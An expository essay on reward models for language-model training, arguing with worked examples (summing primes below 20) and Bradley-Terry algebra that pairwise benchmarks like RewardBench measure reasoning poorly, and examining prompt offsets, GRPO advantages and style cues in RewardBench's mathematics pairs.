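# Why pairwise reward-model benchmarks are a weak test of reasoning

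## Reward models and how they are tested

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and rates how good the answer is, usually with a single number. Developers of large language models use these scores during training, when the language model learns to write answers that score higher. After training, they can also have the language model write several answers to a question and show the user only the one with the highest score. The language model that writes the answers is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards.

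Reward models came into wide use with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI credited for much of the success of the first ChatGPT. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) breaks the method into three steps. Developers first teach a language model to follow instructions. They then collect pairs of answers in which people have marked one as chosen and the other as rejected, and fit a reward model to those judgements. Finally, the language model answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an optimiser adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

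A reward model's score is only a proxy for what people want, so training or selection can keep raising the score while the true quality of the answers falls. This is called overoptimisation. Because a poor reward model can harm the policy that learns from it, researchers have built benchmarks, which are standard sets of test cases, to compare reward models before anyone trains on them.

### One problem, four answers

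A small problem from Lambert's textbook can illustrate how a reward model scores answers. The problem is to find the sum of all prime numbers less than 20, which is 2 + 3 + 5 + 7 + 11 + 13 + 17 + 19 = 77. A policy picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same prompt differently each time. Suppose it produces four answers, and a reward model gives them the scores below. The answers and scores are invented but not unusual.

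| Answer | Final result | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Lists all eight primes and adds them step by step | 77 (right) | 2.0 |
| States the result with almost no working | 77 (right) | 1.0 |
| Neat, well-explained working that counts 1 as a prime | 78 (wrong) | 1.5 |
| Forgets 19 | 58 (wrong) | −0.5 |

The simplest way to use the scores is best-of-N, which samples N answers (four here) and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. The user gets the full solution with 77, and the policy does not change. Only the top-ranked answer matters, so the high score for the wrong answer of 78 does no harm in this case.

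Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm most closely associated with early RLHF, changes the policy. A second network, the value function, predicts how much reward to expect at each point in an answer. PPO makes the words of an answer more likely where the outcome was better than predicted and less likely where it was worse. It also limits how much the policy can change in one update, and RLHF set-ups usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

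Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the value function and compares the answers to one prompt with each other. Each answer's advantage, which sets how strongly training makes it more or less likely, is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. The mean here is 1.0 and the standard deviation about 0.94, so the full solution gets +1.07, the bare 77 gets 0, the neat but wrong 78 gets +0.53 and the 58 gets −1.60. Training on these scores would make the wrong 78 more likely and leave the bare 77, which is correct, as likely as before.

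Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no separate reward model. It trains the policy directly on pairs of chosen and rejected answers, widening the gap between their probabilities relative to a frozen copy of the policy. A reward model can still label the pairs beforehand. For example, it might mark the full solution as chosen and the 58 as rejected.

### Two kinds of reward model

The scores in the table come from a scalar reward model. Lambert says such a model is usually built by adding a small output layer to a language model, which turns its internal state at the last word of the answer into one number. Some papers call this kind of model discriminative. A generative reward model keeps the language model's ordinary text output. It is given the prompt, one or more answers and instructions for judging them, and it writes an assessment from which a program extracts a verdict or a score.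 Given the answer of 78, a generative reward model can work through the list of primes and find that 1 does not belong there. A scalar model has to do any checking in the single pass that produces the number.

The extra writing takes time and computation, and studies disagree somewhat about how much it helps. Lambert notes that generative reward models tend to trail the others on reward-model benchmarks. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) concludes from direct comparisons that, in some reasoning settings, generative models typically do better than scalar models built on the same language model. Both can be true, because which kind does better depends on the subject. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds on a mixture of tasks. The best scalar model averaged 84.1% overall, against 79.5%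 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro acting as a generative judge, but on the mathematics questions alone Gemini scored higher, with 89.8% against 77.6%.

### Preference and correctness

A prior question is what the score should track. Lambert illustrates it with two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, one by Claude and one by ChatGPT. Readers may well prefer one of them, but no fact settles which is better, whereas a question about who is president has a right answer. RLHF developed around tasks like writing these poems, where nobody could write down a rule for quality and human preference was the best available evidence of it.

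Mathematics looks more like the question about the president, so a reward model for mathematics should presumably track correctness. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark that tests human preference and correctness separately. One part holds 16,038 human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. The other holds 2,555 prompts from existing tests of mathematics, science, coding and similar skills, each with 32 sampled answers that a program marked right or wrong. To treat this second part as a test of preference, they had to assume that expert humans would always prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one.

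That seems a fair assumption for experts with time to check. It is much less safe for the ordinary preference data that many reward models learn from, since a person comparing two long derivations may simply choose the one that looks more careful. The invented score of 1.5 for the neat answer of 78 is what we would expect from a reward model trained on such judgements. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, go further and call RLHF ill-suited to reasoning. They argue that it works for broad qualities such as helpfulness, but that reasoning requires many steps of inference that are consistent with each other, a stricter standard than sounding coherent.

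Developers can instead train a reward model on correctness, in two ways that give its score different meanings. They can show it pairs of one right and one wrong answer to the same problem. As Lambert points out, this is still training by comparison, and the score still means only "better than the other one". Or they can show it single answers labeled right or wrong. The score then estimates the probability that an answer is correct, so it can be interpreted without comparing it to another answer's score.

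### Reasoning models and verifiable rewards

The role of reward models in training changed from late 2024. OpenAI's o1 and then R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, were the first successful reasoning models, which are language models that learn to write out long reasoning before they answer. Their training relied heavily on verifiable rewards, which come from a check rather than a learned judgement. For the primes problem, a short program extracts the final result from the answer and compares it with the reference answer, 77. The reward is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. For code, the check is usually a set of unit tests that run the program on known inputs.

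With these rewards, GRPO gives both answers of 77 an advantage of +1 and both wrong answers −1, regardless of how neat the working is. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) describes rewards from rules or verifiers as the dominant way to strengthen mathematical and logical reasoning. According to Lambert, most such set-ups use no reward model, because policies in these domains are much less prone to overoptimisation, and many developers have also removed the penalty that kept the policy close to its starting point.

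However, *Libra* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Chinese company Meituan, names two requirements for the check. Somebody has to supply a carefully annotated reference answer for every problem, and the policy has to put its result in a fixed format so that a program can find it. In mathematics, this is usually a box around the final result. A policy that solves the problem of the primes but writes "seventy-seven" in the middle of a sentence may well get no credit.

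The check also tests only the final result, not the steps before it. Someone who leaves out 2 and 7 but counts 9 as a prime will add 3, 5, 9, 11, 13, 17 and 19, and will also get 77. That solution earns the full verifiable reward. Because the reward depends only on the final result, a policy's answers to a problem all get the same reward if they are all right or all wrong, and GRPO then has no difference to learn from. Many developers therefore sample answers in advance and keep only the problems that the policy solves some of the time, say between 20% and 80%.

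Reward models are still needed where these conditions fail. Another of Lambert's examples, an explanation of opportunity cost, has no reference answer, and the reward has to reflect its clarity and completeness as well as its accuracy. Liu and colleagues add problems whose reference answers would be expensive to obtain or hard to verify, and training that needs feedback on the steps of a solution as well as the final answer. *Libra* expresses the more ambitious hope that, with a good enough reward model, developers could train reasoning on the large supply of unannotated problems.

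Current practice mixes the two sources of reward. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training an open model, includes reinforcement learning on outcomes and an RLHF stage in which all the rewards come from an openly available scalar reward model with a length penalty. The finished model is a checkpoint from that RLHF stage. The choice of reward model can matter even for mathematics. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a recipe for reasoning models, RLHF with a 72-billion-parameter reward model led to about 3% higher accuracy on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, than RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter one.

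Selection after training is the other case without a reference answer, since a user who had one would not need to ask. The common substitute is a majority vote among the sampled answers, which fails when the policy makes the same mistake most of the time. If three samples in four count 1 as a prime, the vote returns 78, while a reward model that could detect the mistake would still select 77. It is less clear how much developers use reward models for this. Lambert reports that, as of 2026, selection by a trained scoring model was not common in open, documented recipes for reasoning models, although Anthropic mentioned it when announcing Claude 4.

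### What a benchmark is for

Many reward models are available; Malik and colleagues evaluated more than a hundred. Frick and colleagues consider the ultimate test of a reward model to be whether RLHF with it produces a good language model. Running that test on every candidate would require training a new policy with each reward model and evaluating each one, which is prohibitively slow and expensive. A benchmark is a less expensive substitute, meant to predict, without a full training run, which reward model will work best.

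The best-known reward-model benchmarks use pairs of answers. *RewardBench* (2024) contains prompts that each have a chosen and a rejected answer, and it covers chat, reasoning and safety. *RM-Bench* (2024) has the same basic format and covers chat, code, mathematics and safety. A reward model passes a pair if it gives the chosen answer the higher score. Its pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs it passes, so random guessing scores 50% on average.

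There are decent reasons for this pairwise format. It matches how most scalar reward models learn, by fitting the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that one item beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. It also needs no pass mark, so nobody has to decide what a score of 1.5 means. And for some outputs, such as poems, it is hard to think of any question to ask other than which of the two is better.

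Pairwise testing is less obviously right for the primes problem. The four answers make four pairs of one right and one wrong answer, and the invented reward model ranks three of them correctly, for a pairwise accuracy of 75%. If a benchmark held only one pair per problem and used the full solution as the chosen answer, the same reward model would score 100%. It would fail only if the pair were the bare 77 and the neat 78. Yet GRPO training uses all four scores at once, and the distances between them matter too. A reward model that replaces a missing reference answer has a harder job still, because it may have to judge a single answer on its own. *Libra* includes a benchmark for that case, Libra Bench, which measures pointwise accuracy, the share of single answers that a reward model rightly judges correct or incorrect.

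Liu and colleagues recommend that developers test a reward model in a way that fits its intended use, and warn that accuracy on isolated pairs may not reflect how well it works in practice. Pairwise accuracy could still be a good guide if the reward models that rank pairs well are also the ones that recognise mistakes in reasoning. Whether they are is an empirical question.

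## What the Bradley-Terry model assumes and what a pairwise score leaves out

Pairwise benchmarks are a weak test of reasoning partly for mathematical reasons. Most scalar reward models learn from pairs through the Bradley-Terry model, whose form limits what their scores can mean.

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model in 1952, as a way to rank competitors from the results of paired contests. As Lambert presents it, every item has a hidden positive strength, and the chance that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. A team of strength 3 therefore beats a team of strength 1 three times in four. Reward modelling writes each strength as exp(r), so that the score r can be any number, positive or negative. The formula becomes

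P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. It equals 0.5 when the two scores are equal and approaches 1 as A pulls ahead.

To train a reward model, developers adjust its network until the formula gives high probabilities to the choices people actually made. For one pair, the quantity to minimise is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

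The four invented answers to the primes problem had scores of 2.0 (full solution, 77), 1.0 (bare 77), 1.5 (neat but wrong 78) and −0.5 (58). They make four pairs of a right and a wrong answer:

| Chosen | Rejected | Gap in score | Probability that chosen wins | Loss | Benchmark result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full 77 | Neat 78 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 | Pass |
| Full 77 | 58 | 2.5 | 0.92 | 0.08 | Pass |
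| Bare 77 | Neat 78 | −0.5 | 0.38 | 0.97 | Fail |
| Bare 77 | 58 | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.20 | Pass |

The misranked pair accounts for more than half of the total loss, so training on these pairs would work hardest on that one.

Pairwise accuracy makes the same comparison but keeps only its direction. The probability is above one half exactly when the gap is above zero, so a pass means the model favours the chosen answer by any amount, and a gap of 0.001 counts as much as a gap of 10. If we multiply all four scores by ten, pairwise accuracy stays at 75%, but the average loss nearly triples, from 0.43 to 1.25, because the model now gives a very high probability to the rejected answer in the pair it gets wrong.

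### Annotators, noise and correct answers

In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) set out assumptions about human annotators under which the formula describes their choices. They assume that every answer to a prompt has a fixed true utility. An annotator perceives that utility with a personal bias added, which can differ between answers, and picks the answer that then looks better. Each annotator's choice is therefore fixed, and the randomness comes from which annotator labels the pair. They also assume that, for every prompt and every pair, the difference between an annotator's biases on the two answers follows the standard logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with somewhat heavier tails than the normal curve. The chance that a random annotator picks A is then the chance that the difference in bias does not outweigh the difference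 in utility, which equals σ(r(A) − r(B)).

These assumptions are sufficient for the Bradley-Terry formula but not necessary. Sun and colleagues point out that the same formula can be derived by putting the randomness in the contest instead of the judge. A normal distribution of biases would give a very similar model, which the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927.

The Bradley-Terry model is reasonable for comparing two poems about a goldfish. Readers' tastes differ, and a utility gap of 0.5 means that about 62% of them prefer the first poem. It is harder to say what the noise represents when one answer is 77 and the other is 78, because the choice between them isn't a matter of taste.

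If people labelled the pairs, the noise must come from their errors, such as missing that 1 is not a prime. The gap between the two utilities then measures how easily people notice the mistake rather than how wrong the answer is. An obvious error on the first line and a subtle one on the fortieth can both ruin a solution, but the subtle one will leave the wrong answer with a score close to that of the right answer. The assumption that the noise is the same for every pair also looks doubtful, since people presumably make more mistakes on long derivations than on short ones.

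If a program labels the pairs, there is no annotator noise, and the right answer wins every time. The logistic function reaches 1 only at an infinite gap between the two scores, so widening the gap always lowers the loss, which is 0.0067 at a gap of 5 and 0.000045 at a gap of 10. The data therefore put no limit on the gap. The gap stops growing because the network has limited ability to tell the two texts apart and because training is short (Lambert gives a single pass through the data as the most common practice). The most natural reading of the gap is then the network's confidence, rather than a difference in utility that annotators perceive imperfectly.

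Sun and colleagues prove that, given enough comparisons and some regularity conditions, a neural network trained this way recovers the true differences in utility. Their error bound has p(1 − p) in the denominator, where p is a probability close to the true and fitted chances that one answer wins. The bound becomes too loose to be useful as p approaches 1, so they recommend comparing answers that are fairly close in reward. Pairing a right answer with a wrong one, as labelled by a program, is about as far from that advice as possible. The network may still rank such answers very well, but the theorem no longer gives much assurance that it recovers the differences in utility between them.

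Human errors also tend to favour the same kinds of answer. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) analyses annotators who attend to only part of what they read and fall back on habits for the rest, such as favouring a familiar format or a concise answer. A consistent habit fits the Bradley-Terry formula perfectly and becomes part of the fitted score. When the habit outweighs the difference in quality that the annotators noticed, the score ranks the worse answer higher. A good fit to the data is therefore no evidence that the score tracks correctness, and a benchmark labelled by similar annotators would not reveal the problem.

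### The scores depend on which answers were compared

Chatbot Arena applies the Bradley-Terry model to whole language models, each of which it compares many times. Sun and colleagues cite 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, so each model appears in over 26,000 on average. In reward modelling, an answer typically appears in only one comparison, which is too few for any method to estimate a separate strength for every answer. A network therefore has to predict the score from the text, so the choice of training texts matters.

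Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) prove in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that if no set of Bradley-Terry scores reproduces people's preferences exactly, the best-fitting scores depend on how often each answer was sampled, even with unlimited data. The proof uses the fact that the fitted model matches each answer's average win rate against the sampled answers, even where it gets individual pairs wrong. An answer's score therefore reflects how it fares against the particular mix of answers sampled with it.

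An invented example shows how this could affect comparisons in mathematics. Suppose annotators spot the false prime in the neat 78 when they see it next to the full solution, because the two lists of primes differ, but often miss it when they compare it with the bare 77, which lists no primes. The full solution beats the neat 78 in 90% of comparisons, the bare 77 beats the neat 78 in only 40%, and the full solution beats the bare 77 in 60%. These preferences contain no cycle, but no Bradley-Terry scores fit them, because the first two rates imply that the full solution would beat the bare 77 about 93% of the time, not 60%.

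If the policy writes the full solution half of the time and each of the other answers a quarter of the time, the bare 77 wins 42.5% of its comparisons on average and the neat 78 wins 32.5% (counting an answer against its own copy as a draw), so the correct answer scores higher. If the policy writes the full solution only a tenth of the time and splits the rest evenly, the averages are 44.5% and 50.5%, and the wrong answer scores higher. The annotators' preferences are the same in both cases, but the order flips when full solutions fall below a quarter of the sample.

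Much of the criticism of Bradley-Terry scores concerns cyclic preferences, where A is preferred to B, B to C and C to A. Munos and colleagues show that a population can have such preferences even if each member ranks the answers consistently. This objection is weaker in mathematics, because correctness cannot be cyclic. The score's dependence on which answers were sampled for training seems the more serious worry, since developers often apply a reward model to answers from a newer policy than the one that supplied its training pairs. Munos and colleagues would replace the score with a model that reads both answers and returns the probability that one is preferred to the other. Such a model largely avoids this dependence, but it cannot rate an answer on its own.

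### The prompt offset

A Bradley-Terry score has trouble with single answers as well, for a reason that takes one line of algebra. Take any reward model r and add to its scores an amount c that depends on the prompt x but not on the answer y, so that r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). For two answers to the same prompt,

r′(x, A) − r′(x, B) = r(x, A) + c(x) − r(x, B) − c(x) = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

The added amount, called the prompt offset, cancels, so the probabilities, the training loss and the pairwise accuracy all stay the same. We could add 100 to all four scores for the primes problem and subtract 7 from all the scores for the next problem without changing any quantity computed from pairs within a prompt. Zhao (2026) concludes in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, that a reward model's zero level is arbitrary for each prompt and that the loss does not directly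 show whether an answer is good in absolute terms.

The damage this can do is easiest to see with a threshold. Suppose a benchmark has K problems, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. A reward model scores the correct answer higher every time, but both scores for each problem lie above both scores for the problem before. With two problems, the scores might be:

| Problem | Incorrect answer | Correct answer |
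|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 |

Pairwise accuracy is 100%, but the scores do worse at deciding which answers to accept when all problems share one pass mark. A pass mark of 1.5 accepts the answers scored 2, 3 and 4, including the wrong answer scored 3. A pass mark of 3.5 accepts only the answer scored 4 and rejects the correct answer scored 2. Both pass marks get three of the four decisions right, and no other pass mark does better.

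For K problems, a pass mark below every score accepts all 2K answers, so the K decisions on correct answers are right. Raising the pass mark past the lowest score rejects one incorrect answer, which brings the total to K + 1 right decisions. Raising it past the next score rejects a correct answer, which brings the total back to K. The total keeps alternating this way as the pass mark rises, so the best possible accuracy is (K + 1) / 2K. With 100 problems, that is 101 right decisions out of 200, or 50.5%, barely better than a coin toss even though the reward model has a perfect benchmark score.

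The example is extreme by design, but it shows the exact minimum that a perfect pairwise score guarantees. Every correct answer outscores its partner, so the lowest score in the whole set must belong to an incorrect answer. A pass mark just above that score accepts all K correct answers and rejects that incorrect one, so it gets at least K + 1 decisions right.

Real reward models may not come near this limit. The loss leaves the offset free, but one network scores all the prompts, and it may well give similar answers to similar problems similar scores. A network that has learned to detect errors could use the same internal signal for every prompt, which would keep the offsets small. The algebra shows only that pairwise training does not enforce small offsets and that pairwise accuracy cannot check for them, so measuring them takes a pointwise test.

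*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) objects that Bradley-Terry scores make it difficult to set a trusted threshold for accepting answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that such a score is not a probability of being correct, and advises adding a calibration layer for uses like routing, where a system passes a question on if it lacks confidence in the answer. That layer has to take the prompt into account as well as the score. If it sees only the score and turns higher scores into higher probabilities, it keeps all the answers in the same order, so in the example above the best threshold on the probabilities is right no more often than the best threshold on the scores.

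A more thorough fix is to train on single answers labelled right or wrong, as with outcome reward models, so that the offset is no longer arbitrary. Suppose a correct answer scores 10 and an incorrect one 8. The Bradley-Terry loss for the pair is only 0.13. If training instead treats σ(score) as the probability that an answer is correct, the incorrect answer alone contributes a loss of about 8, which pushes its score below zero.

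*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* combines pairwise comparisons with absolute labels. Its reward model predicts a distribution over a fixed scale of ratings, and some of its training pairs are labelled good, normal or bad to tie regions of that scale to absolute quality. At all four model sizes, from 7 to 72 billion parameters, adding these labels lowered the score on RewardBench and raised it on the correctness part of the benchmark by Frick and colleagues. The 32-billion-parameter model went from 91.3 to 88.9 on RewardBench and from 66.1 to 67.3 on the correctness part. These small differences do not show that one pass mark works across prompts, but they suggest that a developer who selected models by RewardBench alone would have left the labels out.

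Sun and colleagues suggest comparing answers to different prompts, which is another way to tie prompts together. They find no theoretical reason to restrict pairs to a single prompt, and show that under mild conditions annotators label cross-prompt pairs more reliably, because the differences in quality tend to be larger. The comparison makes good sense in mathematics, where a correct answer to one problem should outscore an incorrect answer to any other, though it may sound strange to ask whether a poem is better than a recipe. Training on enough cross-prompt pairs would leave one free constant for the whole reward model instead of one per prompt.

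### Why correct order may be enough

All this may not matter to someone who uses a reward model to train a policy. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model is there to help find better answers, so it only has to rank them correctly, and any increasing function of the true reward will do. They call this property order consistency and compare it to classification, where people use neural networks whose labels are accurate even though their confidence is much too high. The Bradley-Terry model is also meant to give correct probabilities, which on their view is more than the task requires. They also prove that, under some conditions on the noise, a model that agrees closely enough with noisy annotators will agree with the true order most of the time.

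The argument is strong for best-of-N, which picks the answer with the highest score. Stretching, squeezing or shifting the scale doesn't change which answer that is, so pairwise accuracy on answers to the same prompt is at least the right kind of measurement.

The offset is harmless in the main training methods too. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, which contains the offset, so it disappears from every advantage. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, treat two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, and prove that equivalent functions lead to the same optimal policy in standard RLHF. With a penalty of strength β for moving away from the starting policy, that optimal policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

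(starting probability) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

An offset multiplies this quantity by the same factor for every answer to the prompt, so the factor cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to one. DPO depends on this cancellation. Its derivation replaces the reward with an expression that contains an intractable sum over all possible answers. That sum depends only on the prompt, so it drops out of the difference between two answers' rewards.

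A benchmark for these uses should therefore not penalise reward models for their offsets, which have no effect. This is a serious defence of pairwise testing, and it applies to most uses of reward models in the first years of RLHF.

It has two limits. The first is that order consistency is defined over any two prompt-answer pairs, including pairs with different prompts. The reward model in the threshold example fails this definition badly. With 100 problems, there are 10,000 ways to match a correct answer with an incorrect one from the same or another problem, and the correct answer scores higher in only 5,050 of them. A benchmark that compares answers within a prompt tests 100 of those matches, and the reward model gets them all right. Sun and colleagues therefore defend a considerably stronger property than the one RewardBench and RM-Bench measure.

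The other limit is that the order of the scores determines less in training than in selection. In the primes example, GRPO gave the neat but wrong 78 an advantage of +0.53. If the score of the full solution rises from 2.0 to 6.0 and the other scores stay the same, the order doesn't change and pairwise accuracy is still 75%. But the mean rises from 1.0 to 2.0 and the advantage of the wrong 78 falls to −0.21, so training now discourages an answer that it encouraged before. It also discourages the bare 77, which is correct, with an advantage of −0.41. The optimal policy in RLHF also depends on more than order. Adding the same constant to every score leaves it unchanged, but widening the gaps between scores changes it.

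Munos and colleagues construct a case where the distances between scores mislead even though the Bradley-Terry model fits perfectly. Three answers have scores of 0, 2.20 and 0.69, and the policy must write the first twice as often as the second. Mixing the first two in that proportion gives an average score of 0.73, compared with 0.69 for always writing the third. Yet people would choose the third answer over the mixture in 50 comparisons out of 99. Training that maximises the average score would therefore produce the mixture, which people choose slightly less often.

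### When every sampled answer is wrong

GRPO cancels the offset by comparing each answer with its group. With a correctness reward, the policy learns nothing from a group whose answers are all wrong or all right. The standard deviation of the group's rewards is 0, which leaves the advantage undefined, and *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes that standard implementations then set the advantage to 0.

*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compared two versions of GRPO over the course of training and found a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems with no correct sample and relative performance on tests. This does not prove that the problems with no correct sample caused the weaker results, but it helps explain why developers look for a reward that still varies when correctness does not. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) tried two remedies for what it calls the zero advantage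 problem: a reward based on relative length, and adding answers from outside the current sample.

A Bradley-Terry reward model would also fill the gap, since it almost never gives two answers exactly the same score. Suppose a policy's four answers to a hard problem are all wrong, and the reward model gives them −2.0, −2.1, −2.3 and −2.4. The mean is −2.2 and the standard deviation about 0.158, so the advantages are:

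| Answer | Correctness reward | Advantage | Bradley-Terry score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer A | 0 | 0 | −2.0 | +1.26 |
| Wrong answer B | 0 | 0 | −2.1 | +0.63 |
| Wrong answer C | 0 | 0 | −2.3 | −0.63 |
| Wrong answer D | 0 | 0 | −2.4 | −1.26 |

Training now makes two wrong answers more likely, and the push towards answer A is stronger than the push towards the full, correct solution in the primes example, which had an advantage of +1.07. Yet by the reward model's own formula, a gap of 0.4 means that even the best of the four answers would beat the worst only 60% of the time. Dividing by the standard deviation turns this weak preference into a large advantage. Scores of 8.0, 7.9, 7.7 and 7.6 would have produced identical advantages, because GRPO subtracts the mean, so four failures can get the same advantages as four successes.

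*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), which applies GRPO to recommending items, puts bounds on this inflation. For groups of eight with rewards of 0 or 1, the standard deviation varies little among groups that contain both rewards, so the scaling stays within a factor of 1.51 of a constant. This limit doesn't hold for fractional rewards. When the reward is the share of 40 people who named an item, an item named by one person can receive the same advantage as an item named by all 40. Under these conditions, one training run without a length control diverged, but another with that control went well, so the paper describes the bound as a worst case.

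Rewarding some wrong answers more than others makes sense if the ranking reflects how close each came to being right. A solution that sets up the right equation and slips in the last line may deserve encouragement over one that misreads the question, and on hard problems this partial credit could be the only way to make progress. But when a reward model is trained on pairs of one right and one wrong answer, its training includes no labels comparing two wrong answers, so its ranking of them is a by-product. Tests built from such pairs don't examine that ranking either.

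Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, say that a basic flaw of GRPO with graded rewards is that it reinforces wrong answers that score higher than other wrong answers. They expect this to be common early in training and on difficult tasks. GRPO uses the group's mean reward as the baseline it subtracts from each answer's reward. To fix the flaw, CoRPO sets a minimum score for a correct answer and subtracts that minimum instead whenever the mean is below it. With a minimum of 0, all four answers in the table get negative advantages, between −2.0 and −2.4 before any scaling. In their experiments, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to judge candidate solutions. The CoRPO version trained on code did better on mathematics than its GRPO counterpart, and the CoRPO version trained on mathematics did better on code.

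The remedy requires scores whose absolute level is meaningful. Adding 5 to all four Bradley-Terry scores puts them between 2.6 and 3.0, well above the minimum, so the baseline returns to the group's mean and the two wrong answers get positive advantages again. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the minimum is an open problem when rewards are poorly calibrated.

### Which uses need an absolute judgement

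The same distinction applies to other uses of reward models. Suppose a developer wants to build a training set from sampled solutions to problems without reference answers. Keeping the top-scoring solution to each problem requires only an order within each prompt, but it keeps a wrong solution whenever all the samples are wrong. Keeping all solutions above a fixed score is meant to avoid this, but because offsets can differ between prompts, the filter may accept wrong solutions to some problems and discard right solutions to others. A system that must decide whether to show an answer, try again or give up has the same problem, with only one answer to score.

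| Use of the score | What the score has to get right | Can an offset change the outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N, with at least one correct answer | Which answer comes first | No |
| Labelling pairs for DPO | Which of two answers is better | No |
| GRPO on a mix of right and wrong answers | Order and distances within the group | No |
| GRPO on a group that is all right or all wrong | Whether the answers are correct at all | No, but only because the level is lost |
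| Filtering solutions to many problems by a fixed score | Correctness, on one scale for all prompts | Yes |
| Accepting or rejecting a single answer | Correctness, on one scale for all prompts | Yes |

Pairwise accuracy gives direct evidence about the first two rows and partial evidence about the third. Even for these rows, the result depends on which pairs the benchmark contains, because a reward model can rank an easy pair correctly for reasons unrelated to the mathematics.

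## RewardBench's mathematics pairs and their reconstruction in RewardMATH

A reward model can probably rank most of the mathematics pairs in *RewardBench* without checking any mathematics, because people wrote the right solutions and a language model wrote the wrong ones. Older test sets record people's preferences, and annotators disagree so often that accuracy on them reaches at most 60% to 70%, according to *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024). For *RewardBench*, Lambert and colleagues wanted pairs in which one answer is better for a reason anyone can verify, such as a bug or a false statement, so that a good reward model would choose correctly every time.

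Most of their 2,985 prompts come from existing tests:

| Section | Prompts | Main sources |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, two tests of open-ended chat |
| Chat Hard | 456 | MT-Bench answers with similar ratings, and trick questions from LLMBar |
| Safety | 740 | XSTest, Do-Not-Answer and a new set of refusals |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | PRM800K (447 mathematics pairs) and HumanEvalPack (984 code pairs) |

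A fifth section, with half the weight of the others, collects about 17,200 comparisons from the older preference data.

The code pairs cover 164 programming tasks in each of six languages. The chosen answer is a correct program and the rejected one contains a bug. The two often differ by only one or two tokens (words or word fragments), so style is almost no help in telling which is correct.

The mathematics pairs use MATH500, a sample of 500 problems from MATH, a standard high-school-level test. In each pair, the chosen answer is the human-written reference solution and the rejected answer is a wrong solution by a version of GPT-4 without RLHF. Lambert and colleagues took the wrong solutions from PRM800K, a dataset for training process reward models, which score each step of a solution.

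If every pair in the Reasoning section counted equally, code would make up 69% of the section's score. Lambert and colleagues gave the mathematics pairs more weight so that mathematics and code count equally, which makes one mathematics pair worth about 2.2 code pairs. Even so, mathematics contributes only a ninth of the overall RewardBench score. A reward model that improved from guessing to a perfect score on mathematics would gain less than six points overall.

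### Near the ceiling from the start

Lambert and colleagues evaluated more than 80 models. The best, ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, scored 89.0 overall and 97.3 on Reasoning. The Reasoning score weights code and mathematics equally, and no code score can exceed 100, so the model's mathematics score must have been at least 94.6. Language models acting as judges scored somewhat lower on Reasoning, with 92.0 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 84.9 for GPT-4o.

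*AceMath* (2024), a paper on training models to solve and grade mathematics, reported that scores on the RewardBench mathematics pairs were over 95% by the end of that year. A reward model that scores 95% gets about 22 pairs wrong, and one percentage point equals only four or five pairs, so there is little room to tell good reward models apart.

These scores also look too high for the models that received them. ArmoRM has eight billion parameters and is built on Llama 3. According to *AceMath*, Llama 3.1 8B, a slightly newer relative, solves only 51.9% of the problems in MATH. Such a gap is possible because recognising a wrong solution can be easier than producing a right one, but at least part of it has a simpler explanation.

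### What separates the two solutions

The following pair is invented, but it follows the pattern of the mathematics pairs, using the problem of adding the primes less than 20.

| Chosen: human reference | Rejected: model's solution |
|---|---|
| The primes less than 20 are 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19, and their sum is 77. | I need to add up all the prime numbers less than 20. A prime number divides evenly only by 1 and itself. Starting from the bottom, 1 fits that description, so I include it. Next come 2, 3, 5 and 7. Between 10 and 20, I find 11, 13, 17 and 19. The single digits add up to 1 + 2 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 18. The others add up to 11 + 13 + 17 + 19 = 60. The total is 18 + 60 = 78. |

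If we covered every number in both columns, most readers could still guess which solution came from a textbook. A reward model that scores terse prose higher ranks this pair correctly, and so does a one-line program that picks the shorter text.

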